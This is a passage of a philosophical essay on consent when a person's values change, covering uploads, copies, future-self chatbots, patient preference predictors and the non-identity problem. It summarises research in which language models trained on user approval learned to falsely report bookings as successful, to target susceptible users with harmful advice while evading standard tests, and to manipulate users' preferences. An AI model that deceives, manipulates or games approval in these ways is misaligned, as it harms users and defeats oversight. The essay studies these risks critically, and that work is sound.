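| Stage | Connectedness to Ana at 40 | Strength of approval | Product |
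|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana at 50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The upload | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| The person in year 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.3 | | 1.62 |

One possible rule requires unanimity among selves whose connectedness is above 0.5, and treats any approval below 0.5 as a refusal. Only Ana at 40 and Ana at 50 count under this rule, and Ana at 50 refuses, so the plan fails. If the connectedness threshold were 0.85, only Ana at 40 would count and the plan would pass.

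The weighted average is 1.62 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.70, so the plan passes a bar of one half. Dividing each connectedness by 2.3 makes the weights add up to 1, as Pettigrew requires, and gives Ana at 50 about 35 per cent of the total. Even if her approval fell to zero, the average would be 0.63. With her approval at 0.2, she would need more than about 61 per cent of the weight to stop the plan. The weighted average therefore gives very poor protection to someone who has to live through the next stage.

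The average also depends on who calculates it. Ana at 50 would measure connectedness from herself, giving herself a weight of 1 and Ana at 40 a weight of 0.8. If connectedness multiplies along the chain, the upload would get 0.5 and the person in year 1,000 would get 0.125. The average would then be 0.65. With a bar of two-thirds, the same plan would pass when Ana was 40 and fail when she was 50, although none of the four had changed her mind.

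### Fifty copies with one opinion

If 50 copies who agree with the upload replace her, each with connectedness 0.4 and approval 0.9, the products add up to 19.26 and the weights to 21.9. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.88, although nobody has changed her mind and the copies have added no new reason to favour the plan. Seven copies would be enough to raise the average above a threshold of 0.8. Copying could also defeat a plan. If the upload's approval were only 0.1, the average would fall from 0.57 with one upload to 0.15 with 50 copies.

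The obvious fix is to divide the weight the upload would have had equally among the copies. Each copy then has a weight of 0.4 ÷ 50, or 0.008, and the average returns to 0.70. This removes the incentive to make copies for their votes.

A copy could still object that she is a whole person, with as much to lose as the upload would have had, and that her share is tiny only because a technician ran 49 other copies. If he had run just one, she would have had the full 0.4 without being any different. If all selves have equal moral worth, as Viganò holds, it is hard to explain why she counts for a fiftieth of a person. She might add that she has spent thirty years away from the others and now disagrees with them. If she refused outright while the other 49 approved as before, the average would fall by less than 0.004.

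A good answer is to divide authority only over what the copies inherited jointly. Each copy might have a small share in decisions about Ana's savings or the general direction of the plan, but a full veto over changes to her own mind. Similarly, fifty heirs may each receive a fiftieth of an estate, while each keeps the full right to refuse surgery.

It is still unclear how long the copies should share one vote. After thirty years of separate life, it seems unfair to count someone as a fraction of a group that no longer thinks alike. But if each copy gained a full vote once she had changed enough, the AI could make 50 copies, wait, and collect 50 votes. It would be safer to keep each copy's inherited fraction of the vote fixed and give the copies more say only over new matters that affect them separately.

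### A bar that rises with the stakes

Computer scientists have run into a similar choice when trying to specify a goal for an AI that serves a person whose values change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible goals. Some encouraged the AI to influence people in undesirable ways, and the others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable course. For example, scoring each moment by the person's values at that moment would reward an AI for turning a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step would score −100 because Bob would hate it, but each later step would score 100 by his new values. Giving every possible self a veto would prevent this, but it would also block most things worth doing.

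A mixed rule might avoid some of the faults of both approaches. The AI would still get a yes-or-no answer, but it would need more support for steps that are more harmful or harder to undo. If it relied on an earlier self's permission, that self would have to be closely enough connected to the person who would undergo the step. If a step would bind people who did not exist yet, enough of Ana's stages would have to agree, with all copies of one stage sharing a single weight.

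For instance, a six-month trial of the placid temperament might need an average approval of 0.5, and a modification that permanently fixed Ana's aims might need 0.9. If her four stages approved of each step as much as they approve of the whole plan, their average of 0.70 would allow the trial but not the modification. In year 100, when the upload is temporarily unable to answer, a reversible repair might need permission from someone with a connectedness to her of at least 0.3. Ana at 40 would qualify, with a connectedness of 0.4. Permanent copying might need 0.8, so the AI would have to wait until it could ask the upload herself.

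The model for this is a standard that Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed for medical decisions. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) explains that the standard requires more decision-making capacity when a choice could do more harm, and also more certainty that the patient has that capacity. Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported a standard that varies with risk, mostly because it is intuitively appealing and practical. Critics worried about paternalism, among other things.

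Some doctors already work this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman who had anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor decided that she lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech therapist then found that some foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity.

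Bromwich and Millum object that risk has little to do with ability. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four fails because four are harder to juggle, not because they are more dangerous. Bromwich and Millum also imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will save her life, but cannot follow a complicated explanation of whether an extra X-ray is worthwhile. A sliding standard might let her decide about the low-risk X-ray but not about the surgery, even though the surgery is the choice she understands.

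This is a serious objection to treating the standard as a measure of ability. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a risk-sensitive standard as a way of deciding who should have authority over a choice, which is closer to what Ana's case requires. Connectedness is not a skill, and a higher bar would mean only that an old permission was too weak to justify something so serious, not that Ana was bad at deciding. Requiring more certainty is even easier to defend, since people sensibly check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. It also lets the AI make use of its degree of confidence that someone continues Ana. A quick look at the records might be enough before a claimant spends a little of Ana's money, but the AI should check much more before the claimant releases the company from all its promises.

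A sliding standard can also treat agreement and refusal differently. If refusing surgery is the dangerous option, a patient might count as competent to accept it but not to refuse it. Her permission would then mean very little, because only one answer would count. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* argues against splitting the authority to make a choice in this way. The risks of either option can raise the standard, but they should raise it for the choice as a whole. In Ana's case, the AI should not accept weak permission for a treatment but dismiss an equally weak refusal because refusing was riskier.

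Even with that correction, the rule would not protect anyone the others outvoted, so a competent person's refusal of changes to her own mind must stay outside the sliding scale. Bromwich and Millum's own proposal supports keeping some powers fixed. They argue that the power to consent requires only the capacity to value things, while a claim against paternalistic interference requires the greater capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. A man with moderate dementia who takes pride in helping others might still be able to consent to giving blood, even if his carers may stop him from joining a risky drug trial. The upload will have both capacities, so she can refuse to let the AI copy her, however many of Ana's other selves would like it to.

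The rule still draws lines between people who are almost alike. But if someone fell just below a line, the AI would usually only have to ask someone closer, so an arbitrary line would lead to an extra question rather than a veto. The line would matter much more if there were nobody to ask.

Whoever estimates the stakes would also have a lot of power. The woman with the swallowing difficulty regained control of her meals because of a new estimate of the risk. An AI that wanted to continue the plan could call an irreversible step minor. People outside the company should therefore grade the steps before anyone knows which of Ana's selves will be in favour.

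A graded standard would have to cover delay as well, since waiting can do permanent harm. If Ana cannot answer and the bar for treatment is very high, she might die while the AI waits for permission that nobody can give. The AI should then follow the closest competent self who has considered the situation, even if that self's connection to Ana falls short of the usual bar.

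## Approval that the AI predicts or brings about

When Ana cannot answer, or the self who should answer does not exist yet, an AI might rely on a forecast of the answer. It could study everything she has said and written, predict what the upload will think of being copied, and plan accordingly. But because the AI would also carry out the plan, it could make its forecast come true by changing Ana.

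### Conversations with a simulated future self

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere have built chatbots that play an older version of the user. They aim to strengthen *future self-continuity*, the sense of connection people feel with who they will be in several decades, because people who feel it strongly tend to save more and have better mental health. This feeling differs from Parfit's psychological connectedness. A conversation could make Ana feel close to the upload without adding any memory or aim that will last until year 100.

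In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of a chatbot that speaks as the user's future self on people aged 18 to 30. Participants described their lives and hopes, and the language model GPT-3.5 used their answers to write memories for a 60-year-old self. Other software aged their photographs. Of the 344 people in the final sample, 73 chatted with this future self for 10 to 30 minutes. The rest chatted with an ordinary assistant, described their lives without any chat, or only filled in the surveys before and after.

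On seven-point scales, anxiety fell by 0.68 among people who talked with their simulated future selves and rose by 0.21 among those who only filled in surveys. Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 after the conversation, but it also rose by 0.22 among people who only described their lives, so writing about oneself may account for about half of the gain. The conversation had no significant effect on optimism or on how much participants considered future consequences, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not measure participants' choices.

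The instructions to GPT-3.5 described the user as successful in the career he or she had hoped for, and most of the invented memories were based on those hopes, so the older self in these chats was not a forecast. If Ana used such a system to think about her plan, she would talk to an older self for whom the plan had worked.

Two studies from December 2025 used newer models. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) assigned 92 people to talk with either a neutral voice assistant or a future self, which took the form of a text chat, a clone of their own voice, or a talking animated portrait. Future self-continuity rose in all three future-self groups but not in the assistant group, and the format made no significant difference. People who found the conversation more persuasive gained more (a correlation of 0.39). The format did seem to affect what people talked about, as text chats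 dealt mostly with careers, while voice and portrait conversations turned more often to the meaning of life. Albrecht and colleagues measured feelings and attitudes but, again, not decisions.

For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named two options in a real decision they had not yet made, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Some then talked for at least seven minutes with one or more simulated versions of themselves 30 years older, each of whom had taken a different option. A control group thought about their decisions as they usually would.

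Meeting a single future self had an uncertain effect. Among people who met only the self who had chosen option A, 18.4 per cent (seven people) switched to A, compared with 8.1 per cent (three people) of the control group. For option B, the figures were 15.4 and 5.3 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect was clearer among participants who met both selves, 34.2 per cent of whom changed their choice in one direction or the other, compared with 10.8 per cent of the control group.

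In another group, the system also used each participant's stated goals and values to invent a third option, and produced a future self who had taken it. Someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who was a professor of bioengineering. Afterwards, 20.0 per cent of this group preferred the new option, while 2.7 per cent of the control group preferred something other than their original two options. Because nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing a good idea from the effect of hearing it from one's future self.

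Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded participants' intentions just after the conversation but did not check what they later did. Participants who had switched also reported weaker intentions than those who had not. So the simulated selves probably changed some people's stated choices, but it is unclear how many of those changes lasted.

The system portrayed every option as turning out well, so each participant was in effect talking to an advocate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that such systems show several futures by default, label them as simulations and let users correct them. Showing both sides stops the system from favouring one option over the other, but somebody still chooses which futures to show. If Ana's AI showed her a happy upload and an equally happy cured woman who never uploaded, she would not hear from anyone who had refused the cure, or from an upload who regretted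 uploading.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors need a forecast of what she would want. Relatives usually have to guess, and they often guess wrongly. *Patient preference predictors* are meant to help. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then use the patterns to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Critics replied that a decision about one person should reflect her own values rather than what people of her age and religion tend to want.

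Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that would answer this criticism in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model trained further on the patient's own writing, such as social media posts. In a later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proponents compare the predictor to a "digital psychological twin". They accept that some objections have weight but deny that these are reasons not to develop it.

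In 2026 the proponents were still working on a prototype and had not formally tested one. The closest tests use general-purpose models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers created 50 artificial patients from the survey answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of these choices and had to predict the other 20. A similar project, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), concluded that GPT-4 can predict individual preferences, but that its performance can depend on how researchers word the request and arrange the data. GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, which is not a measure of their accuracy, rose only from 75.6 to about 79 as the researchers gave it more information.

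Predicting someone's missing answers to a survey is much easier than predicting what she will want after her values change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes a patient's present preferences about a future condition from the preferences she will have once she is in it. It cites a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care unpredictably. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time about what Ana at 40 wants for the upload, and the upload reverses 30 per cent of those wishes at random. On yes-or-no questions, the AI's predictions would match the upload's own wishes only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

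*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma, which Ana's case illustrates. If she has written clearly about copying, her family can read what she wrote. If she has written nothing relevant, a model trained on her holiday messages may not reveal what she would think. The dilemma seems too strict, since a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. The objection is strongest for questions like copying, which are so unlike anything in Ana's life so far that even a complete record might contain little of use.

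### Whether a forecast can replace an answer

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the usual rule for unconscious adults into a factual question about what the patient would decide if she were able to, and a moral claim that doctors ought to do what she would have decided. Even a very accurate predictor can help only with the factual question. The moral claim is plausible largely because the patient cannot be asked, and it gives an AI no reason to act on a forecast when Ana is awake and able to speak.

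A forecast of approval is therefore evidence of what Ana would say, but it cannot replace her consent. A man who is 95 per cent sure that his neighbour would lend him her car still has to ask, because asking protects her in the 5 per cent of cases where she would refuse. When Ana cannot answer, a forecast can reasonably count alongside the most recent instructions she gave while competent. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a proponent of the personalised predictor, made a similar suggestion to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, saying that relatives and doctors could give such predictions "some weight" without following them blindly.

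Forecasts can also help the AI decide whether to prepare before it asks. If it predicts that the upload will almost certainly refuse to be copied, it should not spend ten years preparing to copy her. If it predicts that she will agree, it can prepare, as long as it is willing to abandon the work if she says no.

Predicting what an unconscious patient would have wanted does not change what she would have wanted, but the AI may influence Ana's views by talking to her every day for a century. Suppose it predicts a 90 per cent chance that the upload will approve of copying, assuming that the AI keeps praising copying until then. The forecast might be accurate but depend more on the AI's plans than on Ana. Someone could test this by estimating the chance of approval if the AI never raised the subject. If that chance were only 20 per cent, most of the predicted approval would be due to the AI's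 influence.

### When the AI's actions change the judge

AI systems already give way to users who want a different answer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI models' advice on the care of elderly people. When patients expressed a preference for the worse option, the models had changed their advice by the fifth turn in 45.3 per cent of cases, compared with 14.5 per cent when the patients were neutral. The figures for family caregivers were almost the same. Over a longer period, an AI could also win approval by changing users' preferences to match its advice.

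Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this second possibility. AI developers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything the AI does. In this model the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she gives in state θ when the AI takes action *a* and the world goes from *s* to *s′*. Each action can change θ as well as the world, so Ana may score the same event differently at different times. Developers must then choose which of her reward functions the AI should serve.

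A small example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. The AI can do nothing, help Ana with a book she is writing, interest her in music, or gradually lower her expectations until almost anything pleases her. Helping with the book leaves her values as they are, and the last two plans change them. Each column shows the total score she would give each plan if she held the values named at the top.

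| Plan | Present values | Values of a music lover | Values after lowered expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with the book | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Interest her in music | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Lower her expectations | −10 | −10 | 10 |

An AI that maximised Ana's final approval would lower her expectations. She would rate that plan 10 at the end, compared with 8 for music and 4 for the book, even though it horrifies her now. An AI that served only her present values would help with the book. It would never interest her in music, which she now considers a slight waste of time, so it would prevent a change that she would later welcome very much.

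The AI could instead act only if a plan is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values Ana might come to have. None of the three active plans meets this standard. Even the book fails, because Ana would find the effort pointless if her expectations fell. The rule can therefore block a plan she wants because of a single set of values that the AI never needs to produce.

The eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare all risk either bad influence or excessive caution, but for different reasons:

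| Goal | Whose values judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Pays for changing her if later scores make up for the cost |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Ignores how she came to have them |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind, or leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
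| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each moment, provided the AI does not alter their natural course | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | Her values now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits quick tricks |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the developers think correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of values she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

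Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as privileged reward. They think the standard way of training language models on human ratings is close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it.

An AI that serves someone's initial values can still have reason to change her. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into writing poetry. This would change his values and he would hate being a poet, but the AI would go on encouraging him because it was serving his old values.

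Making the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. A system that looks one step ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes months, but it may learn to offer clickbait, which gets the user's attention at first but later loses their trust. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss into account.

The scores alone do not show which influence is acceptable. In Ana's example, music and lowered expectations both score badly by her present values and well by the values they would produce. Carroll and colleagues found that they could turn an influence that seemed objectionable into one that seemed desirable by changing the story in an example and keeping the mathematics the same. Whether a change is legitimate must therefore depend partly on how it comes about.

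### Holding on to old values

An AI can also hold people back, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model of assistants that keep a record of their users' past values. While the record pulls a user back, she also learns from surroundings that are slowly changing. If the surroundings change at a constant speed *v*, her values end up behind them by a distance of

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings.

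With typical settings from the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), a user whose assistant exerts no pull stays 0.04 behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles the distance to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. If the assistant with the strongest pull updated its record five times as fast, the distance would return to 0.08. The researchers prove that, in this model, any increase in a fixed pull leaves people worse off when their surroundings keep changing. Simulated groups with a strong pull also took much longer to recover from a sudden upheaval.

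People kept using their assistants during that slow recovery because each assistant still agreed with its user, and people in the model are assumed to judge an assistant by how well it matches their values. Ana's satisfaction with an AI that shared all her opinions could therefore be a sign that neither had learned anything for years.

The theorem rests on the debatable assumption that one set of values is best suited to the surroundings at any time, and that people are worse off the further their values are from it. By that standard, an abolitionist in a slave-owning society is badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. Their result shows that an assistant can slow changes in people's values, but whether this harms Ana depends on which changes it slows.

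### Training an AI on approval

The incentive to change or deceive people also appears when researchers train real language models on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) took a small language model already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

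They also studied therapy-like conversations in which some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else sensible advice. For example, a chef called Mateo wrote that he kept losing his temper with his staff and wife. If the model's notes described him as independent, it praised him for admitting the problem and offered to help him find its causes. If the notes described him as gullible, it told him that his staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

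Safeguards worked poorly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users.

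The users were simulated, and explicit notes about their characters made the susceptible ones easy to find. With subtler clues, the models sometimes had slightly more trouble finding them. But the experiment shows that a high approval rate can hide serious harm to a few people. If the company that runs Ana's plan had 1,000 clients and its AI manipulated 20 of them, the other 980 could truthfully say that it had treated them well.

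In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when users rate a chatbot. A user who rates it straight after a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too hopeful. In the study, a language model played a shopper who consulted a chatbot and decided what to buy. The shopper rated the chatbot only after a model had simulated the outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the shopper needed. The researchers compared training on these later ratings with training on immediate ones.

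They then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on simulated hindsight. Once people learned what they had bought, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot but was 3.71 for the second. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well each purchase met the shopper's needs, with 0 for buying nothing, the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43. Regret rates were 64 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second.

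These are large improvements, but the researchers fixed the shoppers' needs by telling participants what they required. Hindsight let shoppers correct a false belief about a television. If a chatbot had convinced a shopper that high resolution was silly to want, he would also have been satisfied in hindsight.

Ana could avoid this problem by judging the simulated outcome herself at 40, which would separate the evaluator from the evaluated, as Christiano and colleagues do. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulated outcome should not depend on what the chatbot told the user. A simulated upload that always praised the plan would fail that condition. Ana would learn more from a simulation that could show the plan going badly, especially if someone with no stake in the plan had built it.

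### Tests of legitimate change

*Engineered approval* is approval that someone produces by shaping the approver, or even creating her, to give it. An AI cannot entirely avoid changing Ana, since even an honest argument may change her mind. It is hard to tell ordinary influence from the kind that makes her later approval worthless. Four tests seem promising, but each gives a poor answer in some cases.

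The most natural test is whether Ana endorsed the change beforehand. At 40, she might say that she wants to become less restless, or that the AI may argue with her about politics but not use drugs to change her. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot represent such wishes directly, and suggest letting a person's reward function score changes in her values as well as the results. The test fails for someone whose present values are the problem. In another of their examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and endorses his own unhealthy thinking. If the chatbot needed his prior approval for every change of outlook, it could only confirm that thinking, even though he might have come to question it without the chatbot.

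A change might also have to be *open to inspection*, so that Ana or someone acting for her can see what the AI is doing and why. This would rule out the secret campaign in favour of copying. But the targeting experiment shows that an inspection could easily miss the harm. If the AI manipulates 2 per cent of its clients, an inspector who reads the conversations of 50 random clients has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the victims (0.98⁵⁰). She would need to check about 149 clients for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and even then she would have to recognise the manipulation. Openness also does not make an influence harmless. Participants in the digital twins study knew they were talking to simulations, and many of them still changed their choices.

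*Reversibility* protects Ana from mistakes, so a six-month trial of the placid temperament would be safer than a permanent cure. Yet some manipulation is easy to reverse. When the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example stops showing Bob conspiracy theories, he goes back to his old views at the next step. The influence is still objectionable, because while it lasts he wants it to continue and the AI has no reason to stop. Many good changes, though, are permanent. A child who learns to read cannot choose to see print as meaningless shapes again, and nobody thinks her teacher has wronged her.

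The remaining test is whether the AI *selected the change for the approval it would yield*. This comes closest to what is wrong with engineered approval. If the AI would have made the same change even if Ana had ended up hating it, it was not trying to win her over. But doctors often choose a treatment for depression partly because patients are glad of it afterwards, and that seems respectable. The test can also pass a change that makes later approval useless as evidence. Suppose the AI chose Ana's cure only because it worked, and placidity was an unwanted side effect. The AI would not have engineered her approval, but it could still learn very little from that approval if she had become too placid to object to anything.

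Ana's consent at 40 may have made the cure permissible, but how much her contentment at 50 supports the rest of the plan depends on whether she can still say no. Her friends could look for signs that she can, such as whether she still sends back bad food or argues with her sister.

The test of selection is most useful when the AI can reach the same goal in more than one way. Suppose two drugs would cure Ana equally well, but one leaves patients slightly more agreeable. If the company judges its AI by client satisfaction, the AI will tend to pick that drug, and anyone who checks the records will correctly find that it chose an effective cure. To prevent this, the company could stop using satisfaction after treatment to choose between the drugs, and have the AI explain the difference to Ana while she is still restless enough to argue about it.

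## Plans that create new people

The AI can explain the two drugs to Ana, but it cannot explain anything to the new people her plan will create, because they do not exist yet. They cannot consent for the same reason, and since they are not later selves of anyone alive today, no earlier self can consent for them. Ana may agree to give them some of her memories, since those are hers to share. But the arguments for her authority over her later selves do not cover whether these people should exist or what characters they should have, because those questions are not about her own life.

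### A worse plan with no obvious victim

Suppose that in year 100 the AI can create 1,000 new people in either of two ways. Under the quick plan, it starts at once with a design it already has. The people it creates will have good lives, but they will have frequent migraines and die at 50. Under the patient plan, the AI spends ten years on a better design and then creates 1,000 different people, who have no migraines and live to 100. The company chooses the quick plan because it is cheaper.

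Mira, one of the people the quick plan creates, later complains that the company should have waited. The company replies that if it had waited, she would never have existed. Mira agrees that her life is well worth living, so the quick plan was not worse for her than the patient plan. It was also not worse for the people the patient plan would have created, because they never exist.

Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) illustrates it with the fourteen-year-old girl whose later gladness Harman discussed, but focuses on her child. The girl gives her son a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her decision was not worse for her son unless his life is worse than nothing. Policies also affect who is born, on a larger scale, because they change who has children together and when. Parfit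 mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Two centuries after a choice between two energy policies, there might be nobody alive who would have been born under the other policy. So even if Ana's plan created nobody on purpose, it would affect who exists in year 1,000.

The company's excuse will not always be true. If Mira's migraines come from one faulty setting in a stored design, the company could have corrected the setting and started Mira herself ten years later. The quick plan would then have harmed her in the ordinary sense, by giving her a worse life than she could have had.

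Some philosophers accept that a choice was not wrong if the person it created has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* names David Heyd and David Boonin among them. Their view is hard to accept in Gregory Kavka's case, in which a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract that child would never have existed. Boonin suggests that our intuitions mislead us because in ordinary life a person who is badly off has usually lost something. But many people who understand that the child has lost nothing still think the couple acted wrongly.

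Parfit denies that every wrong must have a victim. He compares the girl with another fourteen-year-old, who will become sterile within a year. Both give their children the same poor start, but only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism. The objection to her choice must therefore depend on the alternative she had. Parfit proposes that an outcome is bad if its people have worse lives than others could have had in their place, provided the choice does not affect how many people will live. This principle favours the patient plan, although it gives Mira no complaint.

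The principle does not apply when the options would create different numbers of people. Suppose the company could create either 1,000 people whose lives score 80 for well-being or 100,000 people whose lives score 1 and are barely worth living. Adding up the scores favours the larger group, by 100,000 to 80,000. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Comparing averages would avoid it, but would also count against creating a very happy person whenever the existing population was even happier on average. A company that could run minds cheaply might face such a choice every year, while parents rarely do.

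Other philosophers have looked for a complaint that Mira could make herself. James Woodward imagines an airline that refuses, out of racism, to sell a black woman a ticket. The plane crashes, so the refusal saved her life, but the airline still violated her rights. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue on similar grounds that disregarding a person's claims can wrong her even if she ends up better off.

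Rahul Kumar reaches a similar conclusion by considering types of people. *Navigating Nonidentity* explains his view that someone wrongs a future person by treating her according to a principle that a person of her type could reject. Mira could then complain as one of the people the plan creates, whoever they turned out to be. Hurley and Weinberg doubt that Kumar escapes the problem. Kumar says parents who neglect genetic screening expose their child to an avoidable risk, but this particular child could not have existed without the risk. Mira likewise could not have existed without a design that causes migraines.

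She has a better complaint if the company looked only at the cost and never considered how the new people would fare. The company would then have failed to take the care it owed to anyone it was going to create. Hurley and Weinberg do not say how much care is enough, though they think it matters whether the creator could easily have done better.

### Burdens that nobody agreed to

Seana Shiffrin's argument does not require Mira to compare her life with non-existence. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island but cannot contact them. He flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man owes him an apology and compensation. A rescuer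 may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of danger because she is saving him from something worse, but the islanders were already comfortable, and the gold was only an extra benefit.

Creating a person is more like dropping gold on her than rescuing her. Everyone who lives suffers pain and loss and eventually dies, and nobody agreed to this beforehand. Her creator has not saved her from anything, since nothing bad happens to a person who never exists. Shiffrin concludes that creating people is morally hazardous even when their lives go well. Hurley and Weinberg describe her standard as strict liability, which would make the company answerable for Mira's migraines however careful it had been.

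One reply is that most people are glad to be alive, so they would have agreed if anyone could have asked them. Parfit describes a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but scars the patient's face. The surgeon needs no consent, because he cannot ask and knows that the operation will not be worse for the patient.

Shiffrin answers that the case for relying on imagined consent is much weaker when creating someone, because nobody will suffer if the creator does nothing. The burdens of life may also be severe, and a person cannot escape them without great hardship. A surgeon may know something about his patient's wishes, while parents know nothing about a child they have not conceived. This last point applies less to the AI, which might know Mira's character in detail before creating her. But if the AI also chose her character, it could have picked one that would lead her to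 consent.

Another reply relies on what people say after they exist. Parfit later suggested that when people cannot consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways that they would endorse afterwards. Hurley and Weinberg consider two ways to understand this endorsement. In the first, Mira imagines choosing between a life with migraines and no life at all. Her position is then like that of someone forced by a robber to choose between her money and her life, and her answer would not show that the company treated her fairly. In the second, she is simply glad to exist, which shows only that existing is good for her. A surgeon who performs a nose job on a patient in her sleep wrongs her even if she is delighted with the result. Hurley and Weinberg conclude that being glad is neither consenting nor giving up a claim.

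They are right about gladness, but Mira could also say at 30 that she doesn't mind what the company did and wants nothing from it. If Chwang is right about subsequent consent, this would waive her claim but no one else's. If 990 of the 1,000 new people said the same, the company would still owe something to the other ten.

Shiffrin's argument may prove too much, since it applies to every parent. Singh (2012) argues in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism* that it supports the view that creating people is almost always wrong, a conclusion Shiffrin seems unwilling to draw. Parents can reply that they cannot remove most of the burdens of human life. The argument has more force against a company that designs minds, because it may be easier, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. At the least, the company should set money aside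 for the people it burdens.

### Creating only people who would approve

According to *existential self-determination*, an AI should probably create only minds that would retroactively consent to existing. The post's author, who is fairly happy to exist, hopes to meet this condition by creating similar future selves. The AI judges whether a given mind would consent.

If an AI predicts that a person would wish they had never been created, it has a strong reason not to create them. A prediction that the person would approve is much weaker support for creating them, because a designer can make approval very easy to get. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes minds whose preferences are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind that wanted nothing else might approve of its creation however badly anyone treated it.

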